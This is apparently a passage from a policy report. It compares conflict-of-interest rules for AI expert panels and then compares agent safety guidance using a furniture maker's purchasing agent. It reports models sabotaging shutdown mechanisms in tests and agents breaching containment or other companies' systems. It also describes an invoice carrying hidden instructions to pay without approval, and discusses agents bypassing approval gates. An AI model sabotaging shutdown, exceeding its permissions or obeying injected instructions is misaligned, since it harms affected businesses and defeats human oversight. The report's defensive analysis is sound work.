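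A rule can protect an expert panel from company influence without protecting it from governments. At the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, consider this a more serious problem for the IPCC than its funding. Requiring scientists to disclose their shareholdings wouldn't solve it. The UN's AI panel faced a similar dispute when the General Assembly appointed its members. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Financial disclosure might not reveal a conflict of this kind, because the expert might have no ties to any company.

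The rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI are also uneven:

| EU rule | Independence from companies | From the Commission | From governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job or contract with an AI provider | Strong protection | None | None, unless a public authority is itself a provider |
| No instructions from anyone | Some, but hard to check | Some, but hard to check | Some, but hard to check |
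| Published declaration of interests | Exposes most ties | Little | Little, since the form asks mainly about commercial ties |
| The Commission decides on conflicts and dismissals | Some | Weakens it | Little |

### The EU rules clause by clause

Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires panel members to be independent from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", including the Commission, their own employers and AI companies. Each member must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

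Article 10(1) of the European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel requires members to serve in a personal capacity and forbids them to delegate their responsibilities. A professor on the panel therefore doesn't speak for their university and can't send a colleague to a meeting instead. The university could still influence the professor, though, because it decides on promotions.

The second paragraph bars members from being employees of a provider, or having a contract with one, "which could affect" their independence. That qualification matters because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider, but hardly one that would bias an opinion. In its call for applicants, the European Commission left the qualification out and barred any contract from the time of application. Read literally, the call would exclude most people who use the products they are supposed to assess.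 The Commission can't have meant that, so someone has to judge which contracts could affect independence.

The third paragraph requires members to declare any interest that compromises their independence or that others could reasonably think compromises it. The declaration form covers the past five years of jobs, consultancy, seats on advisory bodies, research support and expert testimony. It also covers patents and current investments of more than €10,000 or 5% of the votes in any one company. Members must include relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, children and parents.

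The fourth paragraph requires members to update the declaration before their appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The form includes "upcoming activities", so a member who has accepted a job at a developer should report it before starting.

The AI Office may take "all appropriate measures" against members who break these rules, including dismissal. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research centre, identifies and manages conflicts of interest day to day. A declared interest isn't automatically a conflict. If Commission staff conclude that it is, they can refuse to appoint the person, exclude them from certain meetings or drafting work, or stop them from discussing and voting on particular items. The Commission must also consider conflicts again each time it assigns a task.

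The secretariat publishes the members' CVs and declarations. However, the Commission asks search engines not to list the declarations and promises to keep them online only while the person is on the panel. This protects members' relatives, who did not apply to be on the panel. Saving a copy now would let a reader check in 2029 who wrote an opinion in 2026 and what interests they had, even if those members have since left.

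### Five invented candidates

Suppose five people apply to join the panel.

The first is a safety researcher at an AI developer, who can't join because the rules exclude employees of providers. Unpaid leave wouldn't help, because the researcher would still be an employee. After resigning, the researcher could apply the next day, because neither text sets a waiting period. The declaration would then include the old job, and the Commission would have to judge whether someone who left so recently can assess former colleagues' work impartially.

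The second is a professor whose laboratory has a grant from a developer. Universities normally sign such agreements themselves, so the professor has no personal contract and the ban probably doesn't apply. The form is broader than the ban and covers support for the applicant or for "the research entity to which you belong", including non-financial support such as free computing time. The professor declares the grant and the Commission decides, but the rules set no threshold. It would make sense to ask what share of the laboratory's budget the grant covers and whether it comes up for renewal during the panel's term. A grant that pays for one student out of 20 is much less worrying than one that pays for the whole group.

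The professor might also be excluded as an employee of an AI provider. The AI Act defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that has built a chatbot for its students could therefore be a provider, and all its professors would be its employees. They are presumably still eligible, because the exclusion is qualified by the words "which could affect their independence".

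The third candidate left a developer a year ago and still owns €200,000 of its shares. The old job doesn't rule the candidate out. The shares are well above the threshold for declaring them, but neither text requires the candidate to sell them or sets an upper limit on holdings. The Commission could keep the candidate away from questions about the former employer, but that wouldn't be enough, because a formal warning about a rival's model could also raise the value of the shares. Excluding the candidate from questions about rivals as well would leave the candidate little to do, so it would be simpler to make selling the shares a condition of joining. The Commission was stricter with the chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice. It chose them for their independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

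The fourth tests agents for a living, and the clients are AI developers. The rules exclude a self-employed evaluator, whose contracts with providers could plainly affect an opinion about them. As worded, the ban doesn't cover an employee of a testing firm, because the firm has the contracts, although the salary comes from the same clients. This is the weakest point in the rules, since they treat two people who depend equally on developers differently. The Commission can still find a conflict after reading the employee's declaration. Even an evaluator from an organisation like METR, which takes no payment for its reviews but uses developers' models for free, would have to consider the question about non-monetary support.

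The fifth is a civil servant in a ministry that wants lighter rules for its country's main AI company. The ban on jobs with providers applies only if the ministry has put its own AI system into service, since the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. The form's question about paid employment doesn't cover the job, because it is limited to businesses and other organisations with largely commercial funding, and the form covers government bodies only for unpaid posts. The job would appear in the published CV, and perhaps under a question about positions in which the applicant defended an opinion on AI.

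The ban on instructions is the only clause that deals directly with the civil servant's situation, but nobody can check whether a minister has phoned with instructions. An organiser could ask the ministry to confirm in writing that it will give no instructions and won't penalise the member for an unwelcome opinion. Even then, the civil servant might sincerely share the ministry's views after years of working there.

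### Who can dismiss the members

The Commission appoints the panel's members, runs the secretariat, settles conflicts of interest, chooses who carries out each task and decides after two years whether to renew each appointment. In the call, it also reserved the right to dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively", a vaguer condition than any in Article 10. Even if the Commission never uses these powers to silence a critic, a member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid disagreeing with it. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove that reason, but the panel's knowledge would go out of date sooner.

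The panel works closely with the AI Office. The office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that developers lost control of, and the panel has contributed questions to these requests since its special meeting in October 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed.

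Helping to write questions that companies have to answer gives the panel more influence than most advisory bodies have. It also makes the panel a poor judge of whether the AI Office handled those cases well. That is acceptable for a body meant to support enforcement, but a parliament that wants an opinion on the AI Office's performance should ask people the Commission didn't appoint.

The Commission has been less open about one of its individual advisers. In June 2026 it named Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the industrial group Siemens, as its special representative for AI. According to Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU*, a member of the European Parliament objected that Siemens had lobbied to exempt industry from the AI Act's stricter rules. A Commission spokesperson replied that there were safeguards against a conflict of interest but declined to explain them,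 citing data protection. That reason isn't very convincing, since the Commission publishes the interests of 60 panel members and tells them beforehand that it will.

### Balance and open meetings in the United States

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act relies more on balanced membership and public scrutiny than on excluding people. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010) explains that Congress passed it in 1972 because many citizens and members of Congress thought advisory committees were wasteful, poorly supervised and too often closed to the public. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Committees must also hold open meetings, announce them in the government's official journal and let the public inspect their records, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Nat. Anti-Hunger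 Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983).

The version of the law in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* also calls for provisions to stop both "the appointing authority" and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. The EU's rules, by contrast, largely rely on the Commission to refrain from such influence.

An American committee could include an engineer from an AI developer if it also included people with other views. The EU panel excludes such engineers, but it doesn't have to meet in public. For guidance on agents, the American approach gives the committee more knowledge and lets outsiders watch how members use it. However, companies will say less about their failures in public.

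Balance is also hard to enforce. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the law requires balance on the executive branch's own committees only "to the extent" applicable, without defining that extent. Courts have generally either declined to decide what a fair balance is or deferred to the agency. A consumer group can complain about a committee full of vendors, but it can't count on a judge to change the membership.

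Agencies have also avoided conflict-of-interest checks by misclassifying experts. Experts appointed as "special government employees" must undergo a conflict-of-interest review, but "representatives", who speak for a group such as an industry or a union, do not. In 2004 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of their own field of expertise, so nobody reviewed their interests. Any organiser can prevent this by deciding in advance which members speak for themselves and which speak for an organisation, and checking the first group for conflicts.

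### When a consortium falls outside the law

The Act covers groups that an agency sets up or uses to get collective advice. It generally doesn't cover people who each give their own opinion, or groups that do joint work instead of advising.

NIST set up its AI consortium for joint research. Only organisations can join, and nobody can take part in a personal capacity, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Members of the EU panel, by contrast, may not represent an employer. Organisations joining the consortium sign a research agreement that limits what they can say publicly about it to one set paragraph, and NIST asks them to submit opinion pieces for clearance. NIST selects members first-come, first-served from those that submit complete letters, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026), so it does not try to balance the membership at that stage.

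These terms suit a project to develop measurements, in which the members' data and equipment matter more than their opinions. They suit Task Group 8 less well, since its members commented on the October 2026 practices for handling incidents with agents, and commenting on a draft is much like giving advice. NIST could probably argue that each organisation spoke for itself and that NIST never asked for a joint recommendation. Even if that is legally right, readers of the practices lose the benefits of balance and open meetings. The agencies could restore some of those benefits by naming the organisations that commented.

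### The National Academies and the IPCC

Congress gave the National Academies separate rules in 1997, after a dispute over whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to their committees. An agency can use a committee's advice only if the Academies published the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment on them. The Academies must also try not to appoint anyone with a conflict of interest relevant to the task, unless the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly.

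This exception would suit panels on agents. An organiser may need someone who has investigated an agent's escape from a test environment, and find that all the candidates work for developers. Under a rule like this, the organiser can appoint one of them but must state publicly that no one else was suitable. The public can then suggest someone the organiser overlooked.

According to Tucker and colleagues, IPCC members declare their interests confidentially to a standing committee, which reviews them. A plenary of all member states sets the panel's conflict-of-interest rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so governments control part of the process meant to keep the scientists independent. Confidentiality may encourage people to declare more, particularly about their families, but outsiders have to trust the committee. The European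 Medicines Agency instead publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish individual declarations too. The panel's preliminary report lists its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding, and it contains no declarations by members. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, discloses that she served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

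The argument became more heated in September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed. Such ties don't show that a donor influenced a finding. But if the panel had published declarations of interest with its first report, readers could have weighed the ties when they read it instead of learning of them from a newspaper investigation.

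### Experts whom a company appoints

Companies also set up expert councils, and no general law governs their independence. The company usually chooses the members, pays for their work and can close the council. A member's freedom therefore depends mostly on the terms they accept before joining.

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, set up and funded an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could publish its own reports, and in 2019 it publicly advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. Axon followed the advice. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members resigned in protest, and the company paused the project.

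The board had no power to stop the announcement, but its members could object in public, which probably had more effect than their vote. A confidentiality clause covering their advice would have prevented them from doing so. The case also shows the limits of resigning, since a member can do it only once and it leaves the company with a board of those who stayed.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, has stronger terms. Meta helped choose the first members, but it funds the board through a trust, so it can't simply stop their pay after a ruling it dislikes. Meta has to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts and respond publicly to its wider recommendations within 60 days. An AI developer could accept the same duty to respond to a council on agents without giving the council a veto over products.

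Experts invited to join a company's expert panel should ask who can remove them, whether they may publish their advice without permission, and how soon the company has to respond to it. If the company won't put the answers in writing, its customers shouldn't treat the experts' names as evidence that the product is safe.

### Whether funding biases experts and disclosure helps

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined four leading North American universities for *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This funding creates a possible conflict of interest, but the study doesn't show whether it changed the faculty's conclusions.

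The evidence on bias is better in medicine. In a 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results for effectiveness about 27% more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsors may choose comparisons that favour their products or publish selectively, and companies that pay for evaluations of their own agents could do both. The 27% figure doesn't carry over to AI, where research methods and publishing habits are very different.

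Disclosure may not correct for such bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people receiving the advice discounted it, but not by enough, and their estimates became less accurate.

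Students guessing at coins are very different from a panel of professionals, who have reputations to protect and colleagues to contradict them. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also reported a more encouraging result in later work. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems to work better as a deterrent than as a warning to readers. An organiser should announce before people apply that declarations will be public, and shouldn't assume that declaring a conflict resolves it.

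### Keeping insiders' knowledge

A long waiting period would keep recent employees of developers off a panel, but in this field it would also exclude much of the relevant expertise. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. The same rule for a panel on agents in December 2026 would limit its former developer employees to those who left by December 2023, when few agents worked well enough to be useful.

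The EU has recently faced this choice for the experts who test models on the Commission's behalf. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued that the draft rules missed ties such as research funding, access to computing power and advisory board seats. Uuk nevertheless proposed letting experts come directly from developers until August 2028, as long as they had no current ties. After that, a conflicting tie to any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Ties from the two years before those 12 months would count only if they were to the provider under evaluation, and they wouldn't necessarily disqualify the expert.

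The argument for this transition is that too few qualified evaluators work outside the companies. But its most lenient period would coincide with the AI Office's first enforcement cases, when companies are most likely to contest the result. It would be safer to let recent employees evaluate other developers' models immediately but make them wait before evaluating their former employer's. The panel could still use their knowledge of the methods, and companies would have less reason to complain about leaked secrets or old grudges.

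*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, has no such transition. The European Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria fit the salaried evaluator better than the panel's rules do, because they cover the testing firm as well as the person. But the Commission only has to weigh them, so a contract from six months ago doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Experts must declare their interests, which Uuk had asked for, and providers can object to an expert.

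Uuk also wanted a 12-month ban on jobs with developers after an appointment ends, since an evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient. The regulation's article on independent experts contains no such ban. The regulation's rules are stricter for outside lawyers and technical advisers whom a company hires to read the Commission's confidential file. If they go to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission. Extending this duty to the evaluators would be a modest first step.

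The AI Office is also developing scores for evaluators' qualifications and their financial and managerial independence. A score can reflect how dependent a firm is, for example whether it earns 5% or 80% of its income from one developer. Experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposal at a workshop in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them probably helped to design requirements that they will later have to meet.

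The most common remedy short of exclusion is recusal, in which a member stays out of decisions that affect their interests. It works well when one member in 60 has a tie to the company under discussion, but four recusals on a panel of ten would leave six people to decide, possibly without anyone who understands the product. A member recused only from the vote can still influence the text, so recusal should cover drafting too, as the EU's rules allow.

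Developers' engineers are often better as observers without a vote than as panel members. They can explain how an agent's permissions work, answer questions and leave before the panel discusses its conclusions. The EU panel can get much the same help from a hearing, though at least three members have to request one. Observers still decide what to tell the panel, so its members should also ask former employees, customers and people harmed by agents.

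On a mixed panel, company employees vote alongside the other members. If the employees come from rival companies, none of them can easily write the guidance to favour their own company's product. But rivals also share some interests. For example, engineers from competing developers may disagree about whose security protocol is best but agree that outside testing should be optional. An organiser can guard against this by keeping company employees in a minority and publishing the votes.

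Many conflicts of interest arise because independent experts have to earn a living, and public funding addresses this. An evaluator with a public salary doesn't need developers as clients, and a university with enough computing power doesn't have to ask developers for theirs. Uuk wants the Commission to pay for training and for independent evaluation organisations. But public funding makes experts depend on whoever provides it, and a government that dislikes a finding can cut the next budget. Tucker and colleagues therefore recommend pooled contributions for the UN panel, so that no single country's money pays for a particular piece of work.

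Even a panel whose members have no financial conflicts of interest may depend on companies for its evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. For guidance on agents, this may be a bigger problem than panel members' shareholdings, because companies hold most of the records of how agents fail. A panel can at least state which of its conclusions depend on company data, and ask for the underlying records before it accepts a figure.

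## How to compare what the documents require

Two guidance documents can both recommend human oversight and still lead a company to opposite decisions about the same AI agent. To find out where documents really disagree, it helps to ask the same questions about each of them:

- Who is the intended reader? A company that rents an agent can't follow advice about training the model.
- Which risks does the document name? Security specialists may leave out discrimination or wasted money.
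- Which controls does it recommend? Each one is easier to compare as an action, with a person responsible and a moment when it happens.
- How precise is it? Two auditors inspecting the same company should be able to agree on whether it follows the advice.
- What is the evidence? It may be a test, a real incident, an invented scenario, another guidance document or nothing.
- What happens to a company that ignores the advice?

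Recommendations within one document can vary a lot in precision. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners recommend "robust input validation", which two auditors could interpret very differently. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which an auditor could check in an afternoon.

The number of recommendations is a poor measure of strictness. The Five Eyes agencies list more than 100 practices, while NIST, NSA and CISA list ten in their October 2026 text on incidents in training and evaluation. But the first of those ten alone covers limited access to tools and data, single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network destinations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

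It is also hard to tell why a document omits a control. The issuer may have rejected it, overlooked it or left it to another document. For example, a text on security incidents has little reason to discuss whether an agent chooses suppliers fairly, so the omission isn't evidence that fairness doesn't matter.

Summaries can make a document look stricter than it is. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) repeatedly describes the Berkeley profile as mandating controls, although the profile is voluntary.

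### Six documents side by side

This table applies the first five questions to six documents. The company text is Anthropic's framework for agents from August 2025.

| Document | Intended reader | Main risks | Main controls | Precision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Excessive access, bad configuration, unexpected behaviour, cascading failures, unclear accountability | Low-risk tasks only; narrow, temporary access; human approval of high-impact actions | High on identity and access, but no definition of "low-risk" | Mostly invented scenarios |
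| IMDA's framework, version 1.5 | Organisations that deploy agents | Wrong, unauthorised or biased actions; data breaches; disruption of other systems | Limits set in advance, human checkpoints, testing, gradual rollout, user training | Clear risk factors, but companies set the thresholds | Company case studies, including two tests |
| Berkeley profile | Developers, vendors, buyers and users | Seven groups, from discrimination to loss of control | Oversight that grows with autonomy, containment, shutdown | A clear scale of autonomy, but organisations choose the triggers | Research, including tests of shutdown |
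| October practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Agents that exceed their task without instruction | Containment, monitoring, shutdown, a checked restart, reporting | Detailed steps, few numbers | Established incident procedures and CAISSI's own testing |
| OWASP's agent list | Developers and security staff | Ten security risks | Preventive measures for each risk | Concrete examples of attacks, but no pass mark | Contributors' experience |
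| Anthropic's framework | Developers of agents | Loss of human control, opaque or misaligned behaviour, privacy leaks, attacks | Five general principles | Low, apart from the product examples | Anthropic's own products |

The last question has nearly the same answer for all six documents, because they are voluntary and none of the issuers will fine a company for ignoring the advice. Ignoring it may still have indirect consequences. A National Law Review article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that their definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The article's author contributes to a task force of NIST's consortium and may overestimate the influence of its work, but the prediction is plausible because courts and insurers have few other texts to use.

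Following a document doesn't guarantee protection either. ASD's ACSC and its partners accept no liability for losses that result from relying on their guidance.

IMDA offers the most practical evidence. In a test that IMDA ran with Google and two other Singapore agencies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had been given as required. IMDA gives no percentage, so readers can't tell how common the problem is.

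The Five Eyes agencies' scenarios are plausible but don't show how often such failures occur. The agencies attribute this to current evaluation methods, which they consider so limited that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible".

### A purchasing agent under each document

Suppose a furniture maker with 80 employees wants an AI agent to take over its purchasing. The agent would track stock, choose suppliers, place orders, match invoices with deliveries, and pay them. Most orders are for screws and varnish and cost less than $2,000, but a timber order can cost $60,000.

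#### The Five Eyes guidance

ASD's ACSC and its partners would probably tell the company not to do this. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and this agent would have access to payments, contracts and suppliers' bank details. They would also want the company to consider simpler solutions. Ordinary software can reorder screws when the stock falls below 5,000, without the risk of misreading an email.

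However, the agencies don't define "low-risk". The company could argue that $200 orders of screws from one fixed supplier qualify. The agencies describe an attacker exploiting a purchasing agent, but they use the example mainly to warn about broad access, and they don't conclude that agents should never buy anything.

They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which may seem odd in guidance that excludes high-risk tasks. Part of the explanation is that they want to stop an agent approved for a harmless task from moving into more dangerous ones. If the furniture maker went ahead anyway, these controls would have it:

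- give the agent its own identity, with credentials that it receives only when it needs them
- check its permissions at every request, since a check at the start can go out of date
- separate the agent that reads invoices from the one that pays them
- let the system's designers or operators decide which payments need a person's approval, never the agent itself
- require several agents to agree on a high-stakes payment before a person approves it
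- keep the agent from changing its own permissions or the logs

The fifth measure offers less protection if all the agents use the same language model, because the same misleading invoice may fool them all.

#### Singapore's framework

IMDA would let the company proceed if it assessed the risks, set limits and accepted whatever risk remained. It gives executing financial transactions as an example of a use with little tolerance for error, and it lists payments among the irreversible actions that should normally need human approval. But its scale of autonomy also includes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which IMDA lets the company choose. The furniture maker could therefore let the agent pay for screws without approval and have a manager approve payments for timber.

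An agent shouldn't have more authority than the person who delegates to it. If a purchasing clerk may spend up to $5,000, the clerk can't authorise the agent to spend $10,000.

IMDA also covers problems that a security specialist might miss. An agent can favour some suppliers unfairly, or invent a stock figure and then order far too much because of it. It may also take over so much of the work that nobody remembers how to buy timber when the agent breaks down.

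IMDA suggests checking whether human approval still works by recording how often people reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. A manager who approves 300 payments in a row, at four seconds each, probably isn't reading them. But a low rejection rate alone doesn't show that approval has stopped working, because it may also mean that the agent's proposals are good.

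One of the framework's case studies resembles the furniture maker's problem. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details. A purchasing manager could set similar limits with a list of approved suppliers and a monthly ceiling. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology and gives no error rate, so its account is useful as an example of a design but is weak evidence that the design works.

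IMDA is not permissive about every product. It advises against using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, for financial transactions without first tightening its settings.

#### The Berkeley profile

The Berkeley team would have the company first rate the agent's autonomy on a scale from L0, where a human controls it directly, to L5, where the user only observes. An agent that suggests orders for a clerk to place would be near the bottom, and one that pays suppliers while the manager reads a weekly report would be at or near the top. PPC Land reports that agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to roles.

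If the furniture maker bought its agent from a vendor, it would ask the vendor to disclose the agent's level of autonomy and write safeguards specific to agents into the contract. This is some of the most useful advice for a small company, which has more control over what it signs than over how the product works.

The team also recommends treating an agent as untrusted when people can't see enough of its reasoning. The company would then run the agent in a closed environment, monitor it carefully and prevent it from affecting the outside world unobserved. Since every payment affects the outside world, the company would have to route each one through a channel it monitors.

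Parts of the profile are too demanding for an 80-person company. It describes three tiers of oversight: automatic monitoring for routine actions, human review for unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee for the most serious. In a company that small, the human reviewer and the senior committee may be the same manager. The team acknowledges that managing the risks of agents takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI.

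#### The October practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for developers testing their models, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents. According to National Law Review, their examples of control incidents, in which an agent exceeds its limits without being instructed to, include an unauthorised financial transaction.

Before starting the agent, the furniture maker would define what it may do, limit its network access to approved destinations and ask senior managers whether they accept the risk. If the agent then bought a year's supply of varnish that the company didn't need, the company would stop it, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials it had used and preserve the logs. The company would also tell the supplier if the agent had compromised the supplier's systems. Before restarting the agent, the company would replay the incident to check that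 the new controls would catch it.

Customers can't carry out some of the steps themselves. The agencies want organisations to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to the extent an investigation needs them. A furniture maker that rents the model doesn't have the weights, so it would need a contract obliging the supplier to keep a copy.

#### OWASP's list and the company advice

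OWASP's list gives the furniture maker's security staff ten kinds of failure to look for, such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory. Staff would work out how each one could happen in purchasing. The list does not cover whether the company should use an agent, and an agent that stays secure but buys bad timber is outside its purpose.

Anthropic wants a person to stay in control of important decisions. In an example from its 2025 framework, an agent that finds a company is overspending on software subscriptions should get approval before canceling any. This suits the timber orders, but the framework doesn't define an important decision or explain how to enforce the approval.

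Other company advice is more practical. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, suggests listing all the credentials and roles an AI system uses, tracing its data, and documenting how it fails. Saul also recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what the company can isolate without stopping its operations. The furniture maker would need to find out before an incident whether it can suspend payments without halting the deliveries its workshop needs.

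#### One suspicious invoice

The documents also differ in what they require a company to do about the same event. For example, a timber supplier's invoice for $18,000 might arrive with new bank details and hidden instructions for the agent to pay immediately without asking anyone.

| Document | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Filter the invoice for hidden instructions and have a person approve the payment |
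| IMDA's framework | Send a manager a short approval request that makes the risk clear |
| Berkeley profile | Check the agent's plan before it acts and refer the anomaly to a person |
| October practices | Treat a resulting payment as a cybersecurity incident, since an outsider instructed the agent |
| OWASP's list | Recognise an attempt to hijack the agent's goal and apply the measures for that risk |
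| Anthropic's framework | Keep a person in control of the payment and secure the agent against hostile instructions |

The furniture maker could follow most of this advice by letting the agent prepare orders and payments but not release them. The company's payment system, rather than the agent's instructions, would enforce the restriction. The Five Eyes agencies might still object, because the agent would see contracts and bank details. The company could partly address that objection by keeping the bank details where the agent can't read them, as Terminal 3 does.

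### Does Berkeley's advice depend on a cooperative agent?

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* praises the Berkeley profile as the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but argues that its controls assume away the problem they are supposed to solve.

The profile recommends checkpoints that bring in a person when, for example, an agent has worked unsupervised for a certain time, has made a certain number of calls to other software, or receives a request outside its scope. The Stanford author argues that these checkpoints come too late, because agents don't work in steps with pauses between them. If the furniture maker sets a checkpoint after 50 calls to other software, the agent could order the wrong timber on the fifth call, well before the checkpoint brings in a person.

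The second objection is about shutdown. The profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. The Stanford Law School author points out that an agent can do this without any wish to survive, simply because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. Switching off one agent also doesn't stop other agents to which it has already given work or credentials. If the purchasing agent has asked a second agent to pay the invoices, the payments will continue after the first agent is stopped.

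The author also objects that the profile's fixed permissions don't suit agents whose tasks grow and change. The author instead proposes their own catalogue of 48 controls, which includes human approval before sensitive actions, a dry run that compares intended with approved actions, and limits on spending.

The best reply is that the profile already contains several such controls. PPC Land describes checks on an agent's plan before it acts, human approval for external communication, fixed protections outside the model's reasoning, safeguards against attempts to avoid shutdown, and strict containment for agents that people can't trust. A team that recommends these controls isn't relying on cooperation. A checkpoint triggered by an out-of-scope request can also work before the action happens if other software intercepts the request.

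The rival controls have the same problem as Berkeley's. An approval gate, whatever it is called, works only if the agent can't bypass it. The Stanford article describes what the 48 controls are meant to do but reports no test in which they stopped an agent that Berkeley's controls would have missed.

The criticism of checkpoints based on time or number of calls is still right, at least for payments. The furniture maker should place its checkpoint where money leaves the company, so that the bank or payment system refuses an unapproved transfer no matter how many steps the agent took to reach it. This also helps with shutdown, because if the company can cancel the payment credentials at the bank, it can stop the payments even when it can't find every agent involved.

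### Do the October practices forget the victims?

The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, who objects to the small group behind the practices, also criticises the content of the practices in TechRadar. The executive finds two gaps that matter to outsiders whom an agent harms.

The definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by hidden instructions. The practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. The executive would add to that list the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in other companies' systems, because those systems produce records that the agent can't write itself.

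The executive's ten recommendations are for companies that an agent might harm. For example, such a company should keep its own logs, be easy for developers to contact, and revoke any access the agent has obtained. Under the October practices, a developer need only revoke the credentials it controls, so the victim has to revoke the rest.

The agencies could reply that a victim doesn't need a special document for this. For the affected company, a break-in by an agent is a cybersecurity incident, which established guidance already covers. The executive partly accepts this by advising victims to report the event as an intrusion. A developer also can't revoke access inside another company's systems, so the limit in the October text is realistic.

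The agencies' practices also call for developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems were only a step toward the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them, according to National Law Review. NIST also plans separate guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, and its workshop report identifies credential revocation as an area that needs more attention, according to ExecutiveGov.

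This is a good answer to the complaint about scope, but it doesn't help with late notification. TechRadar's contributor says logs are typically kept for 90 days. After a delay like OpenAI's 84 days in Australia, a victim that kept logs for that long would have six days to save the oldest records. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, by which time the records would have been gone. General incident guidance can't fix this if the victim doesn't know there was an incident.

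Excluding hidden instructions also causes less trouble than it seems to, as long as nobody waits to classify an incident before responding to it. When the furniture maker finds a strange payment, it won't know at first whether instructions hidden in an invoice misled the agent or the agent acted on its own. In both cases it should stop the agent, cancel its access and save the logs.

### Why the documents differ

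Differences between documents can come from the issuer, the purpose or the date, and a few pairs of documents help to separate the three.

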